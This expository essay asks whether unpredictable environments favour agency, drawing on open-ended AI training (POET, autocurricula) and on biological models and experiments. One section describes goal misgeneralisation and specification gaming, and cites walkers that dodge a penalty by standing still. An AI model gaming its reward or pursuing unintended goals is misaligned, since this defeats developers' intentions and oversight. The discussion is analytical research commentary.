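Suppose an engineer has seen ten designs from a program that designs aircraft. Her prediction error is 5 for the twentieth design and 8 for the thirtieth, so later designs are harder to predict, as novelty requires. After she has studied fifteen designs, her error for the twentieth falls to 3, as learnability requires. A mouse would learn nothing from the designs however long it looked at them, and an alien who had mastered aerodynamics would find nothing new in them, so the program is open-ended for the engineer but not for the mouse or the alien.

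The definition excludes randomness. A television showing static offers nothing new once the viewer has learned that it is static. If the set keeps switching to unrelated random patterns, there is always something new, but learning one pattern doesn't help with the next. Hahn and colleagues made the same point about animals, placing the value of cognition between full predictability and full randomness.

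Something can be open-ended without being an agent, however. Hughes and colleagues grant that a person reading increasingly difficult Wikipedia articles may find the series open-ended until their memory fails, yet an encyclopedia has no goals. The claim that open-ended training produces agents therefore has to rest on how the training changes the learner.

### Worlds that produce their own problems

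Designing training environments by hand is slow. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues call this the "problem problem" in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019). They illustrate it with a solitary version of Go, in which one player places stones on a 19 by 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. A player who finds the best solution, which is to line the edge of the board, has nothing left to learn, whereas the two-player game on the same board has occupied people for thousands of years.

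Leibo and colleagues propose that learners can supply one another with the missing problems through autocurricula. A reinforcement learner must normally give up a reliable reward at times to find out whether something else works better. In an autocurriculum, it can keep doing whatever earns the most reward. Its rivals adapt until its old behaviour stops working, and pursuing reward then leads it to try something new. But the sequence of strategies may repeat, as in matching pennies. If a program trains only against its latest version, it can forget how to beat earlier ones, whose strategies then start to work again. Successful programs therefore usually train against a large and varied collection of their past versions.

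Another approach is automatic environment design, in which an algorithm alters the world to suit the learner. The algorithm is often guided by regret, the gap between the reward the learner earned and the best it could have earned. A high-regret task is possible but not yet mastered. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) uses regret to choose worlds and opponents together. Its method keeps a separate store of high-regret worlds for each opponent, because choosing the hardest world and the hardest opponent separately could miss the hardest pairing. Ashton and colleagues doubted for a similar reason that biologists can separate ecological from social problems.

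The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET, which Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, introduced, generates the tasks and the agents in one process. Each agent is a small neural network that controls a two-legged walker in a flat, two-dimensional world, and each has its own obstacle course. POET starts with level ground and repeats three operations:

1. It copies a course whose walker is doing well and randomly changes the gaps, stumps, stairs or roughness. It keeps the new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and prefers courses unlike those it already has.
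2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. From time to time it tries walkers on one another's courses, and replaces any walker that a newcomer outperforms.

The exchanges matter because a skill that a walker learned on one course sometimes solves another where the resident walker was stuck. POET solved courses that the same training method could not solve from scratch. It does so by producing what Hughes and colleagues describe as a population of specialists, rather than a flexible individual. A rainforest can likewise contain thousands of specialized species. POET also stores the random seed that fixes the details of each course, so that it can reproduce the course exactly. The collection of courses is varied, but a walker training on one of them meets much the same obstacles on every attempt.

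### What AI researchers borrow from biology

*Enhanced POET* (Wang et al., 2020) takes natural evolution as its model because evolution is the only process that has ever produced human-level intelligence. It created both the problem of reaching leaves in trees and its solutions, of which the paper names two, the giraffe and the caterpillar. The caterpillar is an awkward example for the claim that richer environments make AI more agentic, because it lives on leaves with a tiny fraction of a giraffe's nervous system. The same niche can support animals with very different amounts of agency, as northern forests do with ravens and grouse.

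Other researchers borrow particular hypotheses about human evolution. Leibo and colleagues interpret Humphrey's account of human intelligence as an autocurriculum that runs until anatomy stops the brain from growing. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2020), in *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior*, start from human behavioural ecology, which explains human behaviour as a response to major changes in the species' niche. They use its hypotheses to build a framework for how complex environments could lead AI agents to keep acquiring skills. Eppe and Oudeyer (2021), in *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche*, argue that a constantly changing social and cultural environment was the main influence on human intelligence, and that AI research lacks this perspective.

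Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) make the most detailed case in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*. They first argue that learning from existing records is limited, since a program trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment could not have predicted its result. Reinforcement learners produce their own data, but in a small, unchanging world they settle into repeating the same actions and stop learning. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think other agents can keep the data fresh, first through competition, then through lasting relationships and learning from one another, and finally by combining into larger units, as cells did in bodies and people do in cultures.

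Their own examples show that this last step can make individuals simpler. Cells in a body can no longer live alone, and worker castes in insect colonies have smaller brains. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues explain that a clever member may be more useful to the group but is harder to control than a simple one. Human culture is their main exception, since people move between groups and keep their general abilities. A training environment full of cooperating agents might therefore produce a capable team whose members are each less agentic than a system trained alone.

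These borrowings from biology give reasons to try an experiment, but they don't add evidence that unpredictability drove the evolution of agency. An AI paper that cites the arms race between clever primates relies on the same disputed findings as the biological argument. Anyone who cites evolution on Earth as evidence of what rich environments can do also has to count frogs and flatworms, which evolved on the same planet but kept simple nervous systems.

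### Varied environments as the bottleneck

Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that models trained on fixed collections of text and images would soon stop improving much through scale alone. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, extend this argument to agents built on language models. They think the main constraint is now the supply of varied experience, particularly of environments with different rules.

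Zhang and colleagues define an environment by what an agent can do in it, how the environment responds, what the agent can observe and what feedback it gets. For example, if an agent books flights on one website, developers can record more booking attempts or add new tasks on the same site, such as changing a seat. Zhang and colleagues accept that both are useful, but say that neither prepares the agent for a site with different buttons or one that confirms a booking an hour later. For that, developers have to create new sites, either by writing programs that generate them or by training a model to simulate them.

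Training in richer environments could favour flexible behaviour. Suppose one agent follows a fixed routine that scores 90 on the site it knows and 20 on nine others, while another explores each site before acting and scores 60 on all ten. Training only on the first site favours the routine, by 90 to 60. Training on all ten favours the explorer, because the routine averages only 27. The reasoning is the same as in the cognitive buffer hypothesis, with sites chosen by developers in place of a changing habitat.

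The example depends on the agent not knowing the sites in advance. If it can recognise each of the ten and has room to store ten routines, it can score 90 everywhere without exploring. Variety alone then produces a longer list of habits. Rules that the agent could not have learned beforehand favour working things out, and this is the kind of unpredictability that matters for animals.

Zhang and colleagues discuss the objection that careful design may matter more than quantity, since feedback from a badly built environment teaches the wrong thing. They largely agree with another objection, that many agents will only ever work in one stable setting, where adding tasks is enough. Critics also doubt that skills learned in artificial worlds will carry over to real ones. Zhang and colleagues reply that controlled rule changes help researchers study adaptation, which uncontrolled real-world data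 rarely allows. The reply is reasonable, but it defends the use of artificial environments for research more than it shows that they produce general agents.

### From varied training to learned goals

The safety version of the claim concerns the kind of program that training finds. Suppose an agent has to get through a maze with 20 left-or-right junctions. For one maze, it can store the 20 correct turns. There are just over a million possible sequences of turns, and storing them all would take about 21 million turns. A network too small to do that needs a general procedure, such as representing the exit as a goal and searching for a route. If varied training favours such procedures, it may produce systems that pursue goals of their own, which may not match those their developers intended.

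The argument's weak point is that a general procedure need not involve planning. Someone who keeps one hand on the wall will get out of any maze whose walls are all connected, so adding more such mazes doesn't make planning necessary. Planning a route works better only if something makes the simple rule fail, such as a time limit or detached walls. As with the thermostat, simple control is enough while the cues remain reliable, so the kind of variety in training matters more than the amount.

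If training does produce a goal, developers can't tell from the reward what that goal is. If every training maze has a green door at its exit, an agent that seeks green doors gets the same reward as one that seeks exits. The two behave differently only when a green door is somewhere else. Hughes and colleagues list this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, among the risks of agency in open-ended AI, along with specification gaming, in which a system gets its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. They think these dangers become critical when systems train in broader simulations or keep learning in the real world. But if door colours vary from maze to maze, the agent that seeks green doors starts to fail during training, where its developers can see it. So richer environments could make AI more likely to become goal-directed, but less likely to learn some wrong goals.

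Hughes and colleagues raise another difficulty with directing such systems, which are unpredictable by design. People can oversee them only if they understand at least part of what the systems produce. Once people can't understand any of it, the output is no longer learnable to them, and by the definition above the system is no longer open-ended from a human point of view.

### Architecture

Most of these arguments focus on improving the environment. Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, instead recommends studying how natural agents are built. His stages of agency differ in architecture, so a lizard raised in a richer environment would still lack a squirrel's executive tier.

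In POET, for example, the walkers meet harder and harder courses, but they all have the same network, with 24 inputs, two layers of 40 units and four outputs. Information runs one way through about 2,800 adjustable connections and offsets, and the network keeps no memory of the previous moment. Training can make a walker much better at jumping gaps but can't give it working memory, because the designers fixed a network structure that doesn't allow for it. In the scheme of Barron and colleagues, a walker would need a different type of nervous system to have working memory.

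This objection is weaker for systems with larger networks and built-in memory. Training may organise their connections so that one part of the network supervises another, although nobody designed a supervisor. Whether this counts as a new architecture or as new learning inside an old one is partly a matter of definition. Selection built the architecture in animals, so Tomasello's point doesn't rule out a role for the environment. But it does suggest that training that can adjust only the strengths of connections in a fixed design leaves out much of what evolution could change.

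### Where the analogy breaks

The analogy between evolution and AI training matches up their parts roughly as follows.

| Evolution | AI training | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Niche | Task distribution (the range of tasks a system trains on) | Organisms reshape one another's niches; designers set the limits within which tasks can vary |
| Generation | Training update | Selection works through births and deaths; an update changes the system directly according to its results |
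| Lifetime | Episode (one attempt at a task) | An animal dies once; an agent can fail and start again thousands of times |
| Survival and reproduction | Reward | Nobody chooses what makes an animal fit; designers choose the reward |
| Energy for the brain | Computing power | The animal has to find the energy; the developer pays for the computing |

The row on generations blurs two timescales. An update resembles evolution because it changes what the agent brings to its next attempt, but it also draws on the agent's own successes and failures, as learning does. The closest equivalent in AI to change within an animal's lifetime is a world whose rules the agent must discover within a single episode. If the rules shift slowly over many updates, training can follow them by adjusting the network, as genetic evolution tracks slow changes in climate.

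Large brains need a lot of energy, which may be why most lineages never evolved them. This difference favours the AI version of the claim, because a developer can make an agent's network a thousand times larger without the agent having to find more energy. POET subtracts a little reward for the effort of the walker's motors, much as movement uses an animal's energy, but it subtracts nothing for the size of the walker's network. AI agents still face limits from outside, such as the tasks they are given. AdA is an agent trained on a huge set of game-like tasks in a simulated 3D world, and Hughes and colleagues report that its new abilities began to level off after about a month because of the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the network.

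POET's reward works against the claim. An animal in an unpredictable habitat has to find food, avoid predators and raise young, and these needs can conflict, so it may gain from weighing one against another. A POET walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. However strange the terrain becomes, the walker earns nothing for pursuing any other goal. Walkers that trained from scratch on the hardest courses often avoided the penalty by stopping at the first dangerous obstacle and standing still until time ran out.

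## When unpredictability favours flexible control: models and selection experiments

An agent that books flights benefits from exploring each site only if it could not have learned the sites beforehand. Biologists who model animal learning add a second condition, that what an animal learns must stay true long enough to be useful. The ecologist David Stephens combined the two conditions in 1991, arguing that learning has an evolutionary advantage when events change between generations but are regular within each one (summarised in Bergman and Feldman 1994, *On the Evolution of Learning*). Natural selection could build in the right response if nothing changed between generations, and there would be nothing worth learning if nothing stayed the same within one.

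### Why change alone does not favour learning

Imagine an animal that makes ten choices in its life. Each is between the same two actions, such as looking for food under leaves or under bark. At any given time, one action is right and earns one unit of food, and the other earns nothing.

One type of animal inherits a fixed rule and always looks under leaves. If *q* is how often that action is right, it earns 10*q* on average. The other type is a learner. It guesses the first time and is right half the time. After that it repeats whatever last worked and switches after a failure, since with only two actions a failure reveals which one was right. Each later choice is therefore right as long as conditions haven't changed since the one before. If *r* is the chance that conditions persist from one choice to the next, and learning costs one unit of food in time and brain tissue, the two types earn:

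Fixed rule: 10*q*

Learner: 0.5 + 9*r* − 1

| How often the fixed action is right (*q*) | Chance that conditions persist (*r*) | Fixed rule earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 5 | 8.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 8.05 |

In the first row, conditions last for 20 choices on average, so an animal's own experience is a good guide for most of its life. But if the two conditions are equally common, those its great-grandmother was born into match its own only about 52% of the time, so selection can do almost nothing to fit the lineage to current conditions. In the second row, conditions are as unpredictable as a coin toss. The fixed rule does as well as before, but the learner's net gain halves, because its experience is now useless and learning still uses resources. In the third row, looking under leaves is nearly always right, so the learner uses resources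 to discover what the animal with the fixed rule does from birth.

With *q* at 0.5, selection favours learning when *r* is above 0.61. With *q* at 0.7, *r* has to be above 0.83, and if *q* is above 0.85, selection doesn't favour learning even if conditions never change during the learner's life. More change between generations lowers *q* toward 0.5 and strengthens selection for learning, but more change within a lifetime lowers *r* and weakens it. If a habitat becomes more erratic on every timescale, selection for learning could therefore strengthen or weaken.

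The learner needs regularity, not stability. If *r* were 0.05, the action that had just worked would almost certainly fail next time. An animal that repeated it would lose food overall, but one that always switched would earn 8.05. Bergman and Feldman describe an approach that fits this case. It treats learning as the ability to build a representation of the environment and use it to predict what comes next, which requires regular signals and an animal that can detect the regularity.

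Learning also does better when an animal makes more choices. Under the conditions in the first row, an animal that made only two choices would gain 0.45 by learning and 1 by following the rule, but learning does better once the animal makes at least four. Over hundreds of choices, the gains from learning can make up for a brain that uses much more energy. This supports the explanation that brain size and lifespan are linked because long life evolved first.

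Real learners are also slower than the one in the example. When a reward comes only some of the time, one failure doesn't show that conditions have changed. *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* reports an experiment in which fruit flies were rewarded this way. Staying after a win and switching after a loss matched the flies' behaviour poorly. When the odds of reward changed, the flies took 15 to 20 trials to settle into a new pattern. Such a fly would still be adjusting at its tenth choice, so for many animals conditions need to last much longer than the example suggests.

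The cost of one unit is an assumption, but some cost is inevitable. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* starts from a theoretical result that free information can never reduce an organism's fitness. Likewise, without the cost in the example, the learner would tie with the fixed rule in the second row, and also in the third if it began with the inherited action instead of a guess. When information has a cost, an organism can do better by not collecting it.

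Some animals seem to follow this logic. Eliassen (2009) describes two closely related parasitic wasps that both use a simple, unresponsive strategy when their hosts are spread evenly. When the hosts are clustered, the wasp that attacks many kinds of host adjusts its behaviour to its recent encounters, because finding one host then suggests that others are near. The wasp may still be no better at predicting where a cluster will be than where a lone host will be.

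### What a cue can be worth

In the ten-choice example, information is either useful or not. Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010), in *The fitness value of information*, worked out how much it can be worth to organisms that must commit to one form before they know what the year will be like, as a desert seed does when it germinates.

Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, and a plant can develop into a wet-year form or a dry-year form. The wrong form dies. A lineage that produced only wet-year plants would die out in the first dry year. It would do best to produce half of each form, so that half its plants survive every year. Spreading the risk this way is called bet-hedging.

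Now suppose there is a cue, such as an early shower, that correctly indicates the coming year 80% of the time. If every plant obeyed it, the lineage would die out the first time the cue was wrong. The best response is for 80% of the plants to follow the cue and 20% to do the opposite. Then 80% survive in four years out of five, and 20% survive in the fifth. Because each year's survival multiplies the last, the long-run average is the geometric mean:

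0.8^0.8 × 0.2^0.2 = 0.606

Without the cue, the figure was 0.5, so the cue improves survival by a factor of 1.21 per generation.

This equals the amount of information the cue carries. Entropy is one bit when wet and dry years are equally likely and 0.722 bits once the plant has the cue. The difference is the mutual information between the cue and the environment:

I = 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits

One bit corresponds to one doubling of the population, so 0.278 bits corresponds to a factor of 2^0.278, or 1.21. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues proved that mutual information is an upper limit on a cue's fitness value, and that a lineage reaches this limit when it can hedge in exactly the right proportions, both with and without the cue.

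A gain of 0.278 doublings per generation amounts to nearly seven times as many descendants after ten generations, so selection would strongly favour plants that respond to the cue over plants that ignore it. But the fitness value is also, by definition, the largest reduction in growth rate that the ability to use the cue can make up for. Here, any sense organ or nervous tissue needed to detect the shower must lower the number of surviving offspring by less than 17.5%. A cue that is right 80% of the time cannot make up for a larger reduction, however unpredictable the years are.

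A cue's value is often lower, because the wrong form usually has some chance of surviving, so avoiding it matters less. In one example from Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues, the first form has a fitness of 5 in its own kind of year and 1 in the other, while the second has 3 in its own and 1 in the other. If the two kinds of year are equally common, a cue that always revealed the kind of year would carry one bit of information but would be worth only 0.65 doublings.

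The limit rests on the assumptions that each year's conditions are independent of the last, that all individuals in a generation face the same conditions and receive the same cue, that each individual commits to one form for life, and that selection favours the highest growth rate over many generations. These assumptions fit desert plants fairly well but most animals badly, because an animal gathers information through its own senses and makes many decisions.

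Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2019), in *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells*, relaxed the assumption of a shared cue and showed that when individuals sense the environment separately, the signal is on average worth more than its mutual information, because selection favours those that happened to get a better signal. For example, if each plant has its own detector that is right 80% of the time, about 80% of the plants get it right every year. The lineage no longer has years when nearly every plant is wrong, so it doesn't need to hedge.

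| How often the cue is right | Most doublings per generation, shared cue | Growth factor, shared cue | Growth factor, separate detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 1.02 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 0.278 | 1.21 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 1.44 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The last column applies only when the wrong form dies and the detectors make their mistakes independently. Separate detectors have the greatest advantage over a shared cue when the cue is right about 80% of the time, and none when it is useless or perfect. Sterelny's argument for checking several cues also concerns cues that are informative but unreliable. Individual senses are therefore worth more in an unpredictable world than the original limit implies, and an animal that makes many decisions can benefit from them repeatedly.

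In a model of individuals that switch between two states, *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) finds that each additional bit of information adds less value than the one before, but always some. If this holds for animals too, a crude detector would provide much of the benefit, and a more elaborate one would be worthwhile only if it used few extra resources. That would help explain why so many lineages in erratic habitats have simple nervous systems.

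### Plasticity, bet-hedging and genetic tracking

Learning is one kind of phenotypic plasticity, an organism's capacity to change its behaviour or body in direct response to its environment. *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds* contrasts plasticity with two other ways a species can cope, bet-hedging and adaptive tracking (also called genetic tracking). In adaptive tracking, the genes that suit current conditions become more common.

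Desert plants show how bet-hedging lowers average growth but reduces the risk of extinction. Some of their seeds stay dormant for a year or more, which requires no information or decision by the seed. In a simple example, wet and dry years are equally likely, a seed that germinates leaves six seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, and a dormant seed survives unchanged. If all the seeds germinate, the lineage averages three seeds per seed per year, but the first dry year kills it. If half germinate, it has 3.5 seeds per seed after a wet year and 0.5 after a dry one. Its average is only 2, but its geometric mean is 1.32, so it grows by about a third a year in the long run.

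In 2015, Botero and colleagues simulated evolving populations to find out when each strategy does best. *Is there plasticity in developmental instability?* notes that plasticity can suit predictable, infrequent changes such as the onset of winter, and cites their work for the point that other strategies can do better when changes are too frequent, too large or too hard to predict. Plasticity has drawbacks, and an organism that keeps changing into the wrong form gets no benefit to offset them.

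*Evolution of anticipatory effects mediated by epigenetic changes* quantifies the boundary in another set of simulations, which vary a predictability parameter, *P*, and a parameter *R* that is higher when the environment changes more slowly. With modest costs, some form of plasticity consistently evolved when *P* was at least 0.3 and *R* was below 100. Reversible plasticity, which lets an adult change more than once, evolved only when the environment changed quickly, at an *R* of 10 or less. Behavioural flexibility is a form of reversible plasticity, so it required an environment that changed quickly but was still predictable enough.

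Roughly, the models imply this pattern:

| Pattern of change | Strategy favoured | What adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, over many generations | Genetic tracking | The mix of genes in the population |
| Fast, and cues foretell it | Plasticity, including learning | The individual |
| Fast, and nothing foretells it | Bet-hedging | Nothing; offspring differ from the start |

Unpredictability in the strict sense belongs in the last row, where agency is least needed. Only some of the plasticity in the middle row involves agency. A mammal that grows thicker fur as the days shorten, for example, is plastic without exercising agency.

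The number of offspring a species has also affects how much it benefits from plasticity. In the models of *Adaptive and nonadaptive plasticity in changing environments*, adaptive plasticity helps populations persist when each period tends to resemble the one before (a high *r* in the ten-choice example). Plasticity is especially important for animals with few offspring, such as many birds and mammals. Species with many offspring may get by on genetic change or random variation unless conditions change relatively fast. This matches the two kinds of bird in cold regions, where ravens rely on flexible behaviour and ptarmigan on large clutches.

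Living populations do not always follow the models. *Evolution of thermal tolerance and phenotypic plasticity* describes a selection experiment in which temperatures rose and fell predictably over periods longer than a generation. Theory predicted that the populations would track these changes genetically, but half the replicates adapted to the extreme warm temperature and the rest to a less extreme one, a pattern that looked more like bet-hedging. The swings may have been too large for genetic change to keep up. *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability* found no sign that less predictable environments produce more varied development in annual killifishes, although varied development would be a natural way for them to hedge.

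Field evidence is also hard to interpret. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues point out that when seeds germinate at different times or tadpoles mature at different ages, it is often difficult to tell random variation from a response to cues. Behaviour raises the same problem. Even genetically identical animals in the same surroundings behave differently, and the paper on behavioural drift explores whether random changes in an individual's behaviour could be a strategy for unpredictable environments. An observer might mistake such changes for flexible responses to cues.

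### Selection experiments on fruit flies

The models would be more convincing if researchers could watch learning evolve. Comparisons of living species depend on guesses about their ancestors, and Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) add in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* that even present-day change is hard to measure. Theorists also mean different things by "change". In a selection experiment, researchers set the conditions and know whether those conditions came before a change in learning.

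Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, bred flies for 51 generations under conditions they expected to favour learning. The flies could lay their eggs on different substrates, one of which contained quinine, a bitter chemical. The researchers then removed the quinine, and flies had the advantage if they had learned which substrate was bitter and still avoided it several hours later. According to the review *Origins of Knowledge*, experiments of this kind show that selection can improve associative learning in flies. So fly populations contain enough genetic variation for learning to evolve within a few dozen generations, at least in a laboratory.

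That experiment did not show which aspect of change favours learning. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, separated two aspects over 30 generations of flies. The fixity of the best action is how consistently the same choice is best from generation to generation. The reliability of experience is how well a fly's early experience indicates the best choice later. In the ten-choice example, experience misleads a learner only if conditions change. Experimenters can set the two separately, making early experience misleading even in a population where the best action never changes.

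By Stephens's argument, flies should evolve an unlearned preference where the best action is fixed, whatever they experience, and learning where the best action varies and experience is reliable. If the best action varies and experience is unreliable, neither should help much. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), the doctoral thesis that Aimee Dunlap wrote with Stephens as her adviser, draws on the fly work and studies of memory in blue jays to conclude that reliability and change both matter in the evolution of learning and memory. The experiment's chief contribution is to separate two components of "change". Learning becomes more valuable when the best action is less fixed, but less valuable when experience is less reliable.

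The second experiment was about prepared learning, animals' tendency to learn some associations more easily than others. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning* describes how rats easily learn to connect an illness with a taste but not with a light or a sound. The usual explanation is that taste was a better guide to bad food as rats evolved. Dunlap told UMSL (2014) that before her study such explanations were "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking". Nobody had shown that a history of reliable associations produces the bias.

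In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) paired quinine with colours or odours for 40 generations of flies and varied how reliable each pairing was. The flies' learning abilities came to track the reliability their ancestors had experienced. For instance, populations for which odour had been the reliable cue became better prepared to learn from odour.

This is the most direct evidence that features of the environment cause learning to evolve, and it partly counts against the idea that unpredictability drives cognition. Unreliable pairings are unpredictable, yet the flies learned best when their ancestors had experienced reliable ones. The results also suggest that selection improves specific abilities rather than general ones, as with paper wasps' skill at learning faces. A fly that learns quickly about odours is not necessarily more flexible in other ways.

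The experiments also tested something much simpler than executive control. The flies only had to associate a substrate, colour or smell with a bitter taste and remember the association. A few dozen generations of selection on variation that flies already have may not reveal much about how squirrels evolved the ability to compare two routes to a nut. Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition*, a page from Dunlap's laboratory, reports that the evolved populations died out when the laboratory closed during the pandemic, so no new experiments can be run on them. The team had already used some of them to study the costs of learning and its effects on gene expression, and is still analysing the data.

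### When planning beats habit

Planning is closer to what Tomasello means by the executive tier. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) asked in which habitats an animal benefits from imagining the results of its actions. They started from the observation that land animals generally have more elaborate cognition than fish, for no obvious reason. When vertebrates began to move onto land about 380 million years ago, they could see about a hundred times farther, which gave them time to think when they saw a distant predator.

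They simulated a prey animal that tries to cross a grid of 15 by 15 cells to a place of safety without being caught. The predator is 1.5 times as fast on average. It runs straight at the prey with 75% probability at each step and otherwise moves at random. The prey uses one of two ways of choosing its moves:

- Under habit, it picks a complete path that has worked before, preferring the more successful ones, and follows it to the end whatever the predator does.
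- Under planning, it simulates possible moves of its own and the predator's likely replies before every step, then acts on the results and plans again. In the most powerful version, it examines 5,000 imagined states, enough to look about six moves ahead. The shortest way to safety is fourteen moves, so even this planner can't see its whole route.

Mugan and MacIver first ran the simulation in an empty grid representing open water, and varied how far the prey could see. Prey that saw further survived more often, and planning further ahead helped them more than it helped short-sighted prey. But the successful paths nearly all followed the edges of the grid. Once the prey had stored such paths, habit did about as well as the most powerful planning at every visual range, so seeing further did not by itself make planning necessary.

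They then added obstacles that blocked movement and sight, with 20 random layouts at each of ten levels of clutter. They measured clutter by entropy, which is zero in an empty grid and rises as the numbers of blocked and open cells become more equal. The prey could see as far as the obstacles allowed. Planning clearly beat habit only at middle levels of clutter.

| Clutter (entropy) | Approximate share of cells blocked | Planning against habit |
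|---|---|---|
| Low (0.0–0.3) | Up to 5% | No significant difference (p > 0.05) |
| Middle (0.4–0.6) | 8–15% | Planning had the higher survival rate (p < 0.0001) |
| High (0.7–0.9) | 19–32% | No significant difference (p > 0.05) |

The p-values measure how hard it is to put the difference down to chance, not how many more prey survived. They do establish that planning's advantage lies in grids with patches of open ground next to patches of cover, which Mugan and MacIver compare to savannas. In those grids the prey could wait behind an obstacle, or draw the predator to one side and escape on the other, and which move worked depended on what the predator had just done. Prey following a memorised path could not adjust to this. In dense clutter, there were too few routes for planning to make much difference.

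Planning outperformed habit only when the prey could see far and had cover. When Mugan and MacIver limited the prey's sight to between one and five cells in the most varied grids, planners did no better than habit-driven prey with a long view (p = 0.28), because the planners lost track of the predator too often and made fatal mistakes. More uncertainty about the predator's location made planning less useful, just as more frequent change made learning less useful in the ten-choice example.

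A measure of how gaps are distributed in a landscape linked the grids to real habitats. Planning significantly outperformed habit in grids resembling land habitats (p < 10⁻⁹), but not in those resembling coastal water with small patches of seagrass (p = 0.07) or densely structured places such as coral reefs (p = 0.3).

The prey didn't need to plan all the time. Mugan and MacIver also tested a hybrid that followed habit in poorly connected parts of the grid and planned when entering or crossing well-connected ones, where it had more options. In complex grids, its survival was not significantly different from that of a full-time planner (p = 0.09). Planning less often saves computation, because the amount needed grows exponentially with each further step ahead, while habit needs the same amount however long the path. The hybrid is also a simple case of executive control, since something has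 to determine when to switch from habit to planning. Rats appear to do something similar. When a rat pauses at a difficult junction in a maze, the brain activity that represents its position runs ahead of it along the possible paths.

The main weakness of the comparison is that it tests planning against a weak alternative. Once the habit-driven prey sets off, it never reacts to the predator, so it lacks even the feedback loop of Tomasello's lizard, which turns when the beetle turns. Mugan and MacIver did not test prey that moved away whenever the predator came close and otherwise headed for safety, which would have been a stronger alternative. If such prey survived as often as the planner in savanna-like grids, the simulation would be evidence for feedback control and not for planning.

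The planner also had unusual advantages. It knew the whole map, had an accurate model of the predator's behaviour, and used no food or time to think. Real prey have to learn the map and the predator's habits, and the predator keeps chasing while they think. The simulated predator, however, was simple and could not plan. A predator that anticipated the prey's tricks might make planning more valuable, or less valuable if it became unpredictable enough.

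Living animals give the theory some support. Cats and birds of prey use cover when they hunt, and the jumping spiders and cephalopods that show the best evidence of planning among invertebrates also have exceptionally sharp sight. But cephalopods live in water, so living on land can't be essential. Reptiles are harder to explain, because many live on land and see well, yet there is less evidence that they plan. Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning may also require a large brain and the faster neural processing that comes with a warm body, in which case the right kind of habitat would not be enough. Energy-based explanations place the same limit on brain size.

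They also doubt that planning began with chases. Early mammals probably first planned in more stable settings, such as finding a safe way around a predator's den, and turned the route into a habit once they had learned it. Chases on patchy ground would then have favoured planning that could not become habit. In the simulations, the need for such planning depended on both a patchy habitat and a moving predator. Without cover, the prey could rely on the edges of the grid, and if the danger had stayed in one place among the obstacles, a remembered path around it would have been enough.

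## Habitat or other individuals: comparative tests and the human lineage

Mugan and MacIver's simulations combined a habitat with another animal, but most studies of brain evolution have tested which of the two mattered more. Many compare primates, whose brains range from less than 2 grams in a mouse lemur to as much as 450 grams in a chimpanzee and about 1,350 grams in a human.

### Fruit against companions

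As a doctoral student, Alex DeCasien noticed that two earlier studies disagreed about which mating system goes with the largest brains. One found that it was monogamy, and the other polygynandry, in which several males and several females live and mate together. Both teams said their results fitted the social intelligence hypothesis. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien (2017) recalls that the most obvious problem was that the teams had compared different species.

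DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, therefore used a much larger sample of 144 species. They controlled for body size and shared ancestry, and compared diet with group size, social system and mating system as predictors of brain size. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, and none of the social measures helped predict brain size.

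This result is compatible with a role for unpredictability. Fruit is clumped in space and time and often has a protective skin, so a fruit-eater may need to remember more and adapt more than an animal surrounded by leaves. But fruit also contains more energy than leaves, which would help to feed a larger brain whatever the brain was used for. DeCasien and colleagues left both explanations open. A third is that fruit is worth fighting over, as in Tomasello's account of the apes, so an apparent effect of diet could partly be an effect of rivals. We can't determine which explanation is right from the share of fruit in a species' diet.

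Susanne Shultz and Robin Dunbar had already acknowledged in 2007 that diet correlates with brain size in primates. They argued that diet limits brain size, while social life selects for a larger brain. On this view, a species whose social life becomes more demanding has to find richer food to fuel the extra brain tissue. This would explain why fruit-eaters have large brains even if finding fruit is not mentally difficult. Shultz and Dunbar also reported that sociality predicted brain size independently of diet, though their samples were fairly small.

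Powell, Isler and Barton (2017), in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, tested this with two large datasets on primate behaviour. They included home range, the area that an animal or group uses, which DeCasien and colleagues had left out. Home range was the most consistent predictor of brain size, with larger-brained species ranging more widely for their body size. It appeared in all seven of the best models for the full datasets, while group size appeared in two.

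Powell and colleagues argue that if diet only supplied the energy for a brain that social life had made useful, diet should predict brain size better than home range does. This is not a strong reply, because fruit-eaters tend to have larger ranges, and they acknowledge that the effects of diet and ranging are hard to separate. Range size might even be a better guide to how much good food an animal gets than a rough label such as "leaf-eater". Their stronger evidence against the social hypothesis is that group size rarely helped to predict brain size once they had controlled for the other variables.

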